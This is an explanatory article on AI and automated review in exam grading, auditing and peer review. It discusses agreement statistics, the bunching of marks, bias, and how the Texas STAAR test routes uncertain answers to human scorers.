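# Automated review by AI in grading, auditing and other institutional checks

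## What institutional review is for and which parts machines now do

In institutional review, someone other than the maker of a piece of work checks it for people who will act on the result without repeating the check. Schools mark exams, audit firms examine company accounts, scientific conferences referee papers, tax offices check returns, and insurers check claims. In automated review, software does some or all of the checking. Teachers, auditors and researchers have experimented with such software since the 1960s, but for most of that time it could do only narrow jobs, such as scoring answers to one exam question or adding up a ledger. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and can read a submission and write a judgment of it, have considerably widened the range of jobs software can do.

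### Three parties, three purposes

In a school-leaving exam, a student writes an essay and a marker scores it. An employer who has never seen the essay later uses the grade on a CV to decide whom to interview. The student is the producer, the marker is the checker, and the employer is the relying party.

*The five elements*, a guide from ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, sets out this arrangement for accountants. It calls the producer the "responsible party", the checker the "practitioner" and the relying parties the "intended users". A job counts as assurance (the profession's word for this kind of check) only if at least one intended user is not the responsible party. The practitioner also needs suitable criteria and enough evidence. Often nobody can name the users in advance, as with future investors. ICAEW then allows the practitioner to take the job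 only if a typical user is identifiable, because otherwise there may be no way to tell whether the criteria suit the purpose. Similarly, if the exam's marking scheme rewards length and the employer wants people who can argue a case, the grade is useless to the employer however accurately the marker applied the scheme.

Review finds errors, deters cheating by people who expect to be checked, and gives strangers a verdict they can use. Tax audits show how much the deterrence can matter. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) estimated that an extra dollar spent auditing Americans in the top tenth of incomes yields more than $12, and that a dollar spent auditing the poorer half yields $5. Using audits that the tax office had selected at random, they found that changes in taxpayers' later behaviour bring in at least three times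 as much as the audits themselves, so counting only the errors found would miss at least three quarters of the revenue.

Outsiders can rely on a verdict only if the checker is free to give an unfavorable one. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. When the researchers changed the auditors' incentives in a two-year experiment, the auditors reported more truthfully and falsely certified far fewer plants as compliant. The plants then cut their pollution.

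### What changes when the checker is a machine

In Gujarat, review got better at serving all three purposes. But a change can also make review worse at one purpose and not at the others. For example, a machine that replaces a human checker may find errors as well as a person would, while the people it checks try less hard or cheat more boldly.

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 images. They told about half of them that a graduate student would judge the captions, and the rest that ChatGPT would. The ChatGPT group wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, against 229) in less time (85 seconds against 94). For a given length, their captions were worse by 12% to 20% of a standard deviation, whether human graders or an LLM measured the quality. Workers in this group also appeared nearly twice as likely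 to use outside tools, judging mainly by how often they pasted in text. A worker earned a bonus by ranking in the top 30% among people with the same kind of judge, so a belief that ChatGPT marks leniently cannot explain the gap. These effects are modest and come from a one-off task of about an hour, and it is unclear how far they carry over to work such as preparing a client's accounts.

In *Honesty in the digital age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche ran two experiments with 848 people and found that subjects cheated about three times more when dealing with a machine than with a person. But nobody in those experiments could get caught, so they are a poor guide to audits.

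*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) added the risk of getting caught lying. Each of 170 students privately drew a card with a number from 1 to 6 and reported it, and one winner per session would receive €15 times the reported number. Unknown to the students, 95 of the 100 cards were 2s, so a reported 6 was almost certainly a lie. Either a person or a simple rule-based program (not an LLM) could then check the winner's report. Higher reports were more likely to be checked and bigger lies more likely to be penalized, with the same odds for both kinds of checker. When the students knew these rules, 12.5% told the maximum lie to the human and 9.7% to the machine, which was not a significant difference. When the rules were secret, the figures were 20.9% for the human and 47.4% for the machine.

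That is a large gap, but each group had only about 40 students, and the share who lied at all did not differ significantly between groups. The secret machine mostly changed the size of the lies. If the result holds up elsewhere, it is awkward for the many institutions that keep their scoring rules secret to prevent abuse.

Do strangers trust a machine's verdict? Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, gave customers of a German savings bank investment advice that came either from a machine-learning model alone or from a banker who had seen the model's output and had the final say. The advice was about equally good either way. Customers followed it more closely when a banker was involved, especially for risky investments, and they followed it just as closely when the label mentioned only the banker. A follow-up experiment online pointed to emotional trust in the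 source as the main reason, and gave no sign that people thought the banker had improved the advice. A signature from a human may therefore make people rely on a verdict more without making it any more accurate. (Investment advice is not quite a verdict on someone's work, but the customer's position is much like a relying party's.)

Accountants' clients seem to react differently. The Wisconsin School of Business's *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 115 financial executives valued a patent for a fictitious company and then saw an auditor's estimate. When the company itself used AI, executives moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure if it came from an AI system than if it came from a person. However, the executives were acting for the company that produced the accounts, so the experiment measured their willingness to accept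 correction, not investors' confidence in the final accounts.

### Three technologies, four degrees of automation

A scoring engine is a program that learns from human-scored answers to reproduce the scores people would give. In American state testing, experts usually pick sample answers for each score point, people score a larger batch, and specialists fit a model that predicts those scores from the text (Lorié and Dadey, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*). Such an engine typically works only for the question whose answers it learned from.

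An LLM can score answers without first being trained on a batch of human-scored ones. The institution can give it the marking guide and sample answers that human markers get and ask for a score or a written critique, but it still needs human-scored answers to check the quality of the results. An agent is an LLM-based system that carries out several steps toward a goal with some autonomy, such as opening files, running a search, and choosing what to look at next. In school testing, general-purpose scoring agents are still speculative, as Lorié and Dadey discuss them.

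Scoring engines and LLMs are overlapping categories. The testing company Cambium has used LLMs in its scoring since 2020, configured to sort answers into score categories and not to write anything. Like any other scoring engine, an LLM used this way gives identical answers identical scores, which a chatbot on its ordinary settings may not do.

Institutions also differ in how much of the decision they give the machine. In the smallest role, it provides a second opinion alongside complete human reviews, as in a pilot at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. Reviewers surveyed for *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) said that the LLM's reviews raised points a human would have trouble catching and missed others that a human would probably have caught. A machine can also be the first reader, scoring everything and sending some cases to a person, such as those where its confidence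 is low or the score is close to a pass mark. Texas uses its scoring engine this way for state tests. As sole reviewer, the machine gives a verdict that stands unless somebody contests it. ChatGPT had that role for half the caption writers, whose bonuses depended on its grades. In the largest role, an agent runs the whole review, from gathering the evidence to writing up the conclusion.

The official description of an AI's role can mislead. If a tired reviewer copies out the AI's second opinion, the AI is in effect the only reviewer. Lorié and Dadey suggest looking at how much people depend on the system. A test author who asks an LLM for draft questions can discard them all and write her own. A teacher who can't see how a system derived its recommendations from her students' answers must rely mostly on trust, so the threat to the validity of the result is greater.

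### Two ways to be wrong

Whatever the technology, a checker that must approve or reject can make two kinds of mistake.

| | Checker approves | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Work meets the standard** | Correct pass | False fail |
| **Work falls short** | False pass | Correct fail |

A false fail hurts the producer of the work, who usually notices and complains, while a false pass hurts the people who rely on the work, who may never find out. An institution that counts complaints will therefore underestimate its false passes. A single accuracy figure can also hide them. If 50 of 1,000 tax returns contain errors, a program that approves every return is 95% accurate but catches none of the errors. Raising the pass mark usually reduces false passes but increases false fails, and the right balance depends on how much harm each mistake does.

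All of this assumes that someone knows which row of the table a piece of work belongs in. Sometimes that is easy, because a reviewer can check whether a cited article exists, and a bank statement can settle what someone earned. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) argues that software can take over this kind of verification in peer review, while judgments of significance should stay with people who answer for them. But for an essay or a research paper, the "ground truth" against which researchers measure a machine is often just another human opinion. Trained essay markers often disagree, and when the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gave the same papers to two committees, their decisions matched more often than chance would produce, but not by a very large margin.

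The oldest experiment in the field is reported in Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*. Page printed a table of how far five judges agreed on 138 essays and challenged readers to identify the one that was a computer. They can't, because the correlations between pairs of judges run from 0.44 to 0.61, and the computer's are in the same range as the teachers'. That was a remarkable result for the 1960s, but it also shows that the teachers agreed only modestly with one another. Correlations of that size mean that any two judges shared only about 19% to 37% of the variation in their marks.

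Page also had eight teachers rate each essay for creativity, a quality on which they agreed less than on the other four he tried. His program's estimated correlation with their combined rating was 0.66, which rose to 0.78 once he corrected for the teachers' inconsistency. He concluded that the difficulty lay in the human ratings and not in the machine. This is statistically reasonable, but the corrected figure estimates agreement with a perfectly consistent panel of teachers, who could still be wrong about which essays are creative.

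### From punched cards to language models

Ellis Page told Viadero (1995), in *Making the Grade*, that when he taught high-school English in the early 1950s he noticed that the mathematics teachers had no box of papers to take home at weekends. In December 1964 he began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut. He distinguished "trins", the intrinsic qualities a reader cares about, such as apt word choice, from "proxes", features a computer could count that tend to accompany them, such as the share of uncommon words. Clerks typed 272 school essays onto punched cards, an IBM 7040 measured 30 proxes in each, and a regression found the weights that best predicted the teachers' marks. The weighted proxes correlated 0.71 with those marks. The best single predictors were variation in word length (0.53) and average word length (0.51). Page admitted that his programs largely ignored word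 order.

Over the following decades, auditors began using computer-assisted tools that could read a client's ledger, recalculate totals, look for duplicate payments and draw a sample for a person to examine. These tools applied explicit rules, so they didn't need training on human judgements. Essay scoring took longer to come into practical use, and Page was still testing his system in the 1990s. According to Lorié and Dadey, by the time LLMs arrived, testing programmes had been using scoring engines for some two decades, and well-developed engines agreed with human markers about as closely as the markers agreed with each other. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made a general-purpose language model widely available. Institutions could now try automated review without first collecting thousands of scored examples, so they could use it on material such as research papers, where no two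 submissions answer the same question.

### Why demand is rising now

AI models that can review documents can also write them, which has upset the old balance between producing work and checking it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which nobody can mass-produce. The gap between what machines can produce and what people can check therefore widens. This model is theoretical, so it isn't evidence about any particular school or audit firm. The model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) adds the plausible detail that each further step of checking costs more than the last. A quick look catches the glaring errors, but after that someone has to redo the calculation or call in an expert.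 A reviewer with twice as much work to check and no extra time will presumably skip those later steps.

When text takes little effort to produce, the shortcuts that checkers used to take also become less reliable. On the job platform Freelancer.com, employers could once learn something about an applicant from a tailored cover letter, because it took effort to write. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the platform after it gave some workers an AI writing tool. Letters became more tailored, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers turned to work histories instead. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), which uses data from the same platform, simulates a market in which written applications carry no information about ability. Employers in the simulation hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often than before LLMs, and the least able fifth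 14% more often. The assumption that applications carry no information is extreme, so these figures are better read as an estimate of how much hiring could worsen than as a measurement of actual changes.

The proxies that machine checkers rely on can also stop working, because a proxy is useful only while it tracks the quality it stands for. Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, reports that e-rater, the scoring engine of the testing organisation ETS, gave AI-written essays higher scores than human markers did. E-rater was trained on essays by people, in which polished language and good reasoning usually go together, but in the AI-written essays they often did not.

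An employer who stops trusting cover letters can look at something else, but a conference still has to read its growing number of submissions, and a tax office still needs returns. Using AI for review can be much cheaper than paying people. In the caption experiment, Almog and colleagues paid three graduate students $6,480 to grade the captions, which took them an average of 54 hours each, while ChatGPT graded them all for $11.67 and a day of one author's time. Catalini and colleagues call using AI to verify AI a tempting shortcut, and warn that it creates false confidence when the two have the same blind spots.

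## How machines score student writing

Cheap automated marking is useful to a school only if the marks are close to those a competent human marker would give. How close they are depends on the technology and the kind of writing. Trained scoring engines can agree with a human marker as closely as two human markers agree with each other, but LLMs given only a rubric (the marking guide that human markers use) have done much worse on university essays.

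### Training a scoring engine

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) describes how Cambium built the engine that scores reading and writing answers in the state's school tests. First, two trained human raters independently score each essay in a sample, from 0 to 3 for ideas and from 0 to 2 for conventions such as spelling and grammar. In spring 2024, each question's sample held between 2,515 and 8,144 essays.

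Software then turns each essay into numbers. Some measure features that a programmer chose, such as spelling, grammar and sentence variety. Others represent the essay's meaning. Modern engines often get these from a language model as an embedding, a long list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.

Next, Cambium fits statistical models that predict the human scores from those numbers. It uses 70% of the sample to fit the models, 15% to work out how to combine them, and the last 15% for testing. For essays, one model predicts the first rater's score and another the second rater's. Each gives a probability for every possible score, and the engine reports the most probable sum of the two scores. The test essays must be new to the models, because a flexible model can fit the quirks of the essays it was trained on and then do badly on others.

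Test results can be misleading even on essays the scoring model has not seen, if those essays are unusually easy to score. Two raters had agreed on most of the answers that reached Cambium in time for fitting the model, which made human raters seem to agree more often than they do. A better test is the random sample that people scored over the whole testing period, roughly 30,000 to 42,000 essays per question.

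### Giving an LLM a rubric

An LLM can mark an essay from just an instruction and the rubric, without first being fitted to the task. The wording of the instruction then matters a great deal, because it is the main way to steer the model towards the institution's standards.

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a 2026 report from a project led by Cambridge, tested three LLMs with 27 set-ups each, covering every combination of three choices with three options each. The researchers gave the model no rubric, only the grade boundaries, or the full rubric. They told it nothing about the usual distribution of marks, described the distribution, or described it and warned against bunching marks together. They asked for a mark straight away, a judgment on each criterion and then a mark, or a grade band and then a mark within it.

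The researchers picked the best set-up for each LLM using 153 of their 761 essays, then applied it to all 761. The published results therefore include the essays that guided the choice, which probably overstates the LLMs' performance slightly.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of essays on which human and machine give the same score. But it treats a near miss like a wild one, and it can be high by chance when most essays get the same score. Testing bodies therefore rely on quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for chance and penalises each disagreement by the square of its size:

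QWK = 1 − [Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ] / [Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ]

Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that the human scored i and the machine scored j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. It equals the number of essays the human scored i times the number the machine scored j, divided by the total number of essays. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose a human and a machine each score 100 essays from 0 to 2.

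| | Machine: 0 | Machine: 1 | Machine: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: 0** | 12 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| **Human: 1** | 6 | 38 | 6 | 50 |
| **Human: 2** | 2 | 8 | 20 | 30 |
| **Total** | 20 | 54 | 26 | 100 |

The human and the machine agree exactly on 70 essays. They differ by one point on 28 and by two points on 2, so the observed penalty is 28 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 36. Unrelated scores with the same totals would differ by one point on 50 essays and by two points on 11.2, for a penalty of 50 + 44.8 = 94.8. QWK is 1 − 36/94.8, or 0.62. A machine that gave every essay a 1 would match the human exactly on half of them, but its QWK would be 0.

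How high should QWK be? The usual answer comes from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, by Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012). It has three thresholds:

- QWK or correlation between machine and human scores of at least 0.70.
- QWK less than 0.10 below the figure for two human raters.
- Average machine and human scores less than 0.15 standard deviations apart.

Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues at the testing organisation ETS explain in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (2023) that a value of 0.70 means the machine accounts for roughly half the variance in scores (0.7² = 0.49). They report that all three thresholds are widely used. Texas still applied them in 2024, with an extra limit on how far exact agreement may fall below the human figure. However, Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for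 machines that complement human scoring in high-stakes tests, whereas the Texas engine scores most answers alone.

QWK also depends on the human raters. If they are erratic, even a perfect machine will agree poorly with any one of them. The alternative that Casabianca and colleagues explore compares the machine with the "true score", the average an essay would get from a very large number of raters:

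PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error in predicting true scores) / (variance of true scores)

Estimating the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) requires some essays with at least two human scores, and nobody has agreed on a passing value. But the choice of measure can matter a lot. ETS researchers found a test question with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.86 and almost identical human and machine averages, which would normally be good enough for use, but its PRMSE was 0.25, which indicates poor prediction.

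### How well human markers agree

In the Texas random sample, two raters gave an essay the same score for ideas or for conventions 60% to 74% of the time, depending on the question. Their QWK ranged from 0.67 to 0.84. Human agreement on essays gets about this high at best, and only with trained raters, a detailed rubric and a scale of just three or four points. Lorié and Dadey give 0.7 to 0.8 as the typical QWK between human raters on the essay questions researchers often use to compare engines.

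University lecturers usually mark on a scale of 0 to 100 and have much more freedom in what they reward. According to OpRaise, two human markers' scores for university essays are often only moderately correlated. A machine with a QWK of 0.6 would therefore be a weak rater in Texas but perhaps an ordinary second marker at a university.

By this standard the Texas engine does well. The model trained on the second rater's scores agreed with that rater more often than the first rater did, on all eight essay questions and for both ideas and conventions. A model can agree with each rater more often than the raters agree with each other because fitting it to thousands of scores averages out their random errors, though not the mistakes they share.

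Claims that scoring engines are as accurate as human readers also depend on what counts as an essay. A much-publicised 2012 study by Shermis and Hamner made this claim. Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, objects that half the writing samples were short one-paragraph responses and that the study never defined the writing ability it was supposed to measure.

### Two tests of LLMs on university essays

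For the OpRaise study, 125 psychology students at three British universities volunteered 761 degree essays that lecturers had marked between 2022 and 2025. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the same essays, then averaged the three marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models. The "band" in the table is the British degree class: First (70 and above), Upper Second (60–69), Lower Second (50–59), Third (40–49) or Fail.

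| University | Essays | Same band as human | Average gap in marks | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

The report's summary rounds this to 35–65% agreement. The average weighted by number of essays is about 44%, so the LLMs put more than half of the essays in a different band from the human marker. QWK is below 0.70 at all three universities. OpRaise judges the Cambridge figure, but not the other two, to be close to what two human markers would achieve.

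Student Voice AI's *Cambridge AI marking study finds gaps in agreement with human grades* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, describes Cambridge's essays as invigilated work, Manchester Metropolitan's as coursework and Nottingham's as a mixture. If that is right, nobody can tell from these figures whether the university or the type of task made the difference. As OpRaise concludes, a university therefore can't rely on another's accuracy figure and must test the system on its own essays.

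The LLMs were at least consistent. When the researchers had 100 essays re-marked over five days, Gemini and Claude gave identical marks 98% to 99% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 84% of the time. The LLMs also agreed with each other much more than with human markers, with a QWK above 0.74 for every pair of LLMs. If a university buys a second LLM to check the first, the second may therefore be a weak check.

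*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of two older models, ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, on 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words. The five researchers, four of them from Cardiff University, chose essays from across the range of marks and asked the models to mark each one on seven criteria. There were four conditions. In the simplest, ChatGPT received only the rubric and the essay. In another, it marked all 50 essays in one conversation. In the other two, it also received human marks, either alone or with the marker's feedback.

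The machines' mean marks were fairly close to the human mean of 66.1, ranging from 3.6 marks below it to 7.3 above. But the machines marked individual essays as much as 24 marks below or 21 above the human mark. Times Higher Education reported a gap of 40 marks for an essay, but that was on a single criterion. The researchers also estimated that each extra human mark went with only 0.038 of an extra machine mark. On that estimate, the machine would give about 66 to an essay that the human marked 50, and about 67 to one that the human marked 80.

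Showing ChatGPT marks and feedback from human markers improved its marking modestly and inconsistently. Having it mark all the essays in one conversation with only the rubric made its marking worse. This method produced the highest and most tightly bunched marks of all, and the researchers could only guess why. Only one academic marked each essay, so some of the disagreements between ChatGPT and the academics may be due to human error.

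### Why other studies get better results

Some recent studies are much more encouraging. Kay and colleagues cite three from 2025 as early signs that LLM marks align with human ones on shorter texts: Chen and Wan on physics explanations, Impey and colleagues on science writing, and Sreedhar and colleagues on medical education. They also cite Flodén (2025), who found a strong correlation between ChatGPT's exam grades and teachers'. By contrast, Tensen, Carey and Grainger (2026) had several LLMs critique doctoral work and found very poor alignment with human assessors.

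The length and openness of the task probably explain much of this. A rubric can list the few points a short physics explanation needs, and each is either present or absent. An essay can earn a First in many ways, and the marker has to weigh its argument as a whole. Usher and Faraon (2025) found reasonable agreement on questionnaires that student teams had designed, and Kay and colleagues suggest that such structured work is easier for an LLM to mark.

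The same LLM can also perform very differently as a marker depending on whether it is part of a trained scoring engine or is simply given a rubric. Lorié and Dadey report that researchers who fine-tuned open LLMs (adjusted their internal settings using human-scored answers) reached a QWK of about 0.78 across eight essay questions. A 2025 study that combined LLMs with traditional linguistic features averaged 0.83 on the same essays. Both figures are at or above the usual level of human agreement. By contrast, Lorié and Dadey cite a 2024 test in which GPT-4, given instructions and at most a few examples, was not consistent enough across tasks to rely on. GPT-4 is an old model, but OpRaise's newer models also fell short on essays.

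The choice of statistic can widen the gap further. Correlation is unaffected when a machine marks everyone ten points too high, and agreement is easier to reach on a three-point scale than on a hundred-point one. A headline like "AI matches human markers" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task, the scale and the measure.

### Why marks bunch in the middle

Both university studies found that LLMs score weak essays too high and strong essays too low. Two effects cause this, only one of which is specific to machines.

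Suppose human and machine marks have the same mean of 62 and the same spread, and that they correlate at 0.6. The expected machine mark is then:

62 + 0.6 × (human mark − 62)

An essay that the human marks 78 is predicted at 71.6, and one that the human marks 46 is predicted at 52.4, because of regression to the mean. Very high marks go partly to essays that happened to suit the marker, and a different marker won't like them quite as much. A second human whose marks correlated at 0.6 with the first's would show the same pattern, so it is unfair to blame the machine for all of the gap at the extremes.

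But the machine marks also have a narrower spread, which regression to the mean doesn't explain. In the OpRaise study the spread of the LLMs' marks was between 0.47 and 0.82 of the human spread, depending on the model and university. In the bioscience study, ChatGPT kept as little as 28% of the human variability. If the spread shrinks to 0.7 of the human one, the 0.6 in the formula becomes 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and some essays cross grade boundaries:

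| Human mark | Predicted machine mark, same spread | Predicted machine mark, 0.7 of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 78 (First) | 71.6 (First) | 68.7 (Upper Second) |
| 72 (First) | 68.0 (Upper Second) | 66.2 (Upper Second) |
| 62 (Upper Second) | 62.0 (Upper Second) | 62.0 (Upper Second) |
| 46 (Third) | 52.4 (Lower Second) | 55.3 (Lower Second) |
| 35 (Fail) | 45.8 (Third) | 50.7 (Lower Second) |

These are averages, and individual essays will scatter around them. With the same spread, an essay needs a human mark of about 75 for its predicted machine mark to be a First, and with the narrower spread it needs about 81. The typical essay that a human marker would fail gets a pass from the machine. Appeals won't reveal this, because they will come mainly from strong students who missed a First.

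If the machine's marks are spread as widely as the human's, it awards as many Firsts but gives some of them to different students. If its marks are spread more narrowly, it also awards fewer Firsts. For example, if human marks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 and about 16% of essays reach 70, only about 8% reach 70 when the spread is 0.7 times as wide.

A model fitted to human scores tends to give marks near the middle because the middle is often the safest guess. If an essay might deserve 55 or 75, a mark of 65 can't be wrong by more than 10, and methods that minimise squared error favour such marks. The formulas in Casabianca and colleagues' paper also imply that, unless the machine ranks essays perfectly, the marks that best predict the true scores are less spread out than the true scores.

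It is less clear why an LLM with a rubric bunches its marks, since nobody fitted it to these marks. Kay and colleagues suspect the rubrics, because adjacent bands often differ by a single word, such as "excellent" or "outstanding", and experienced lecturers have a feel for the difference that an LLM may lack. They suggest describing each band in objectively distinct terms, but they haven't tested this. OpRaise told the models the usual distribution of marks and warned them against bunching, but even the best set-ups still bunched. Averaging the three models didn't help either, because they were all biased in the same direction.

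But machine scores don't always bunch together. In the Texas random sample, the spread of the engine's essay scores was 92% to 103% of that of the human scores. The engine had thousands of scored answers to each question, and the scoring scale was short.

An institution can also rescale the machine's marks so that their mean and spread match those of the human marks. Casabianca and colleagues call this a popular method and note that it maximises QWK. In the example above, it would restore the missing Firsts. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the essays, so an essay that the machine wrongly ranked below another stays below it.

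### Length and style

In the OpRaise study, the LLMs gave higher marks to essays that were longer or had a wider vocabulary, more complex sentences or more words that connect ideas. The effects were small, or small to medium for vocabulary, but the same features had almost no relationship with the human marks. Vocabulary affected Gemini's and Claude's marks more than GPT-5.4's.

This is a modern version of the problem with Page's "proxes", but Page's program used word length because it predicted what his teachers thought of an essay. The psychology lecturers apparently gave little or no credit for such features, but the LLMs rewarded them. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't prove that padding an essay would raise its mark. A cleaner test would change an essay's vocabulary but not its argument and have the LLM mark both versions. Essays written by AI tend to have this kind of polish,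 and people have deliberately written nonsense essays that exploit it.

### Bias against groups of students

A machine can agree well with human markers overall and still treat some students unfairly. Suppose one student in ten is still learning English, and the machine marks these students 0.3 standard deviations too low and everyone else correctly. The overall average falls by only 0.03 standard deviations, well within the limit of 0.15. The testing body would detect the unfairness only if it calculated the figures for each group separately.

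Texas does this by sex and for students who are Black, Latino, White, economically disadvantaged or "emergent bilingual", its term for those still learning English. The agency concluded that its combination of machine and human scoring was accurate, reliable and fair. But the agency was judging its own system, and "fair" here means close to the human scores. If the human raters were too harsh on second-language writing, an engine that copied them perfectly would still count as fair.

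There is less evidence about LLMs that work from a rubric. They tend to reward varied vocabulary and complex sentences, which could easily hurt students who write in a second language. OpRaise warns that some groups may suffer more than others and that British universities have duties under the Equality Act, but it did not measure such bias. If human markers give second-language writers below-average marks, however, a machine that bunches all marks towards the middle will tend to raise theirs. It could also hide a real gap that the university would want to know about.

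These effects could cancel out in one course and not in another, so theory alone can't show which students lose out. Lorié and Dadey advise states to test scoring systems for bias against language learners and students with disabilities before relying on those systems. A university would need human-marked essays from each group to run the same tests, and 50 essays, or even 133, will rarely be enough.

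## Statewide tests and the routing of uncertain answers to people

A scoring engine can match human raters well on average and still give thousands of students the wrong score. Having people reread every answer in a statewide test would cost too much, so the engine's score stands for most answers and people score the rest. The rules for choosing which answers go to people, known as routing, determine which of the engine's mistakes people can correct.

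### How an answer reaches a person

In spring 2024, Cambium's engine scored 9.7 million reading and writing answers on STAAR, the Texas state tests. People then rescored 28.2% of them without seeing the engine's scores. A person's score replaces the engine's.

Most of the routed answers, 16.4% of the total, went to people because the engine's confidence was low. The Texas Education Agency explains how Cambium calculates confidence. It takes answers that people have scored and that it kept out of the engine's training, and records whether the engine's score matched the human one. It then fits a second model that predicts a match from the engine's outputs. For example, if the engine puts the probability of a 2 at 48% and of a 3 at 45%, a match is much less likely than if it puts the 2 at 95%. Cambium turns these predictions into percentiles, and any answer below the 10th goes to a person. (The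 total exceeded 10% because Cambium refitted the engine on that spring's answers, and a low rank from either version was enough.)

Because a percentile is only a rank, this rule would send about a tenth of the answers to people however accurate the engine was. It doesn't control how many errors remain.

Another 9.6% of answers went to people at random, as a check on the scoring. The remaining 2.3% were unusual, such as answers with many words absent from the training answers. Most of the answers sent to people had low confidence values or unusual features, though the Austin Chronicle describes the system simply as humans double-checking about a quarter of essays. An answer that looks ordinary and has a high confidence value has only about a one in ten chance of being read by a person.

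Fixed rules give some answers a zero without human review. In spring 2024, the rules covered essays of eight words or fewer, essays at least 80% copied from the test, refusals such as "I don't know", and answers mostly in Spanish. About 10% of essays got a zero this way.

Officials also speak of routing "borderline" answers to people. In the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), a borderline answer is one on the border between two score points. But a student can also be on the border between failing and passing the whole test, even if the engine's confidence in the essay score is high. Until December 2025, Texas did not send an essay to a human reader solely because the student was close to a pass mark.

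### What each extra human reading buys

Suppose an engine scores 1,000 answers, gets 100 wrong, and ranks them all by confidence. If the ranking is any good, the errors will be concentrated near the bottom. These invented figures show what happens as the state sends more of the least confident answers to people, assuming that people score them correctly:

| Answers sent to people | Answers left to the engine | Errors left | Error rate among engine scores |
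|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |
| 100 | 900 | 65 | 7.2% |
| 200 | 800 | 45 | 5.6% |
| 400 | 600 | 24 | 4.0% |
| 600 | 400 | 12 | 3.0% |

Human readers catch 35 errors in the first 100 readings but only 12 in the last 200. A state can lower the error rate by automating less, but each additional error takes more readings to catch.

The agency's figures for spring 2024 allow a rough calculation of how well this routing works, because the random sample represents all answers and the agency reports the low-confidence answers separately. The table compares essay scores for ideas, on a scale of 0 to 6, with scores on one-point questions that asked students to rewrite a sentence or two. Each figure is an average over eight test questions, and the last two rows are calculated from the others.

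| | One-point rewriting questions | Essays (ideas) |
|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence share of scorable answers | 17% | 21% |
| Engine and human disagree: all answers | 4% | 46% |
| Engine and human disagree: low-confidence answers | 15% | 62% |
| Engine and human disagree: other answers | 2% | 42% |
| Share of all disagreements found among low-confidence answers | 62% | 28% |

Routing halved the disagreement among the scores left to the engine on the rewriting questions, but it barely helped on essays. Routing the 21% of essays the engine was least confident about caught 28% of the disagreements, compared with the 21% that a random selection of the same size would have caught. It caught about 37% of the disagreements of two points or more, but roughly 8% of the engine's more confident scores were still at least two points away from the human score.

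A disagreement between the engine and a human rater is not necessarily an engine error, since human raters also disagree with each other, especially about the low-confidence essays that are routed to people. On those essays, two human raters gave the same score for ideas or for conventions only 48% to 63% of the time, depending on the question. This was on average 12 percentage points less often than in the random sample. Sending an essay to a person therefore does not always produce a more reliable score.

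### Why confident errors get through

The confidence value depends on how clearly the engine's outputs favour one score over the others, so it can be high when the engine is wrong. If fluent essays in the training sample nearly always earned high marks, a fluent essay that completely misreads the passage may get a high score with high confidence, because nothing the engine measures reflects the misreading.

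The model that predicts matches also needs to learn from examples of mismatches, and unusual kinds of mistakes provide few. In Texas, Cambium took its examples from the same unusually easy batch of answers that it used to refit the engine, so they included few essays that human raters score differently.

Only the random sample reliably brings the engine's confident errors to a person. Reviewers correct about a tenth of those errors this way, and the state can use the sample to estimate how common they are and act on the rest. The agency told the Chronicle that if an engine no longer matches human scoring closely enough, it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores all the affected answers. David DeMatthews, a professor of educational policy at the University of Texas, told the paper that over time "People stop checking," so he worries about whether this monitoring will last.

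### The zeros of December 2023

Texas redesigned STAAR in 2023 to include six to seven times as many written answers, and adopted the engine largely to avoid paying people to score them all. The agency announced the change that autumn and published the details in December, the month it first used the engine on live tests. Some educators told The Texas Tribune that the decision had surprised them.

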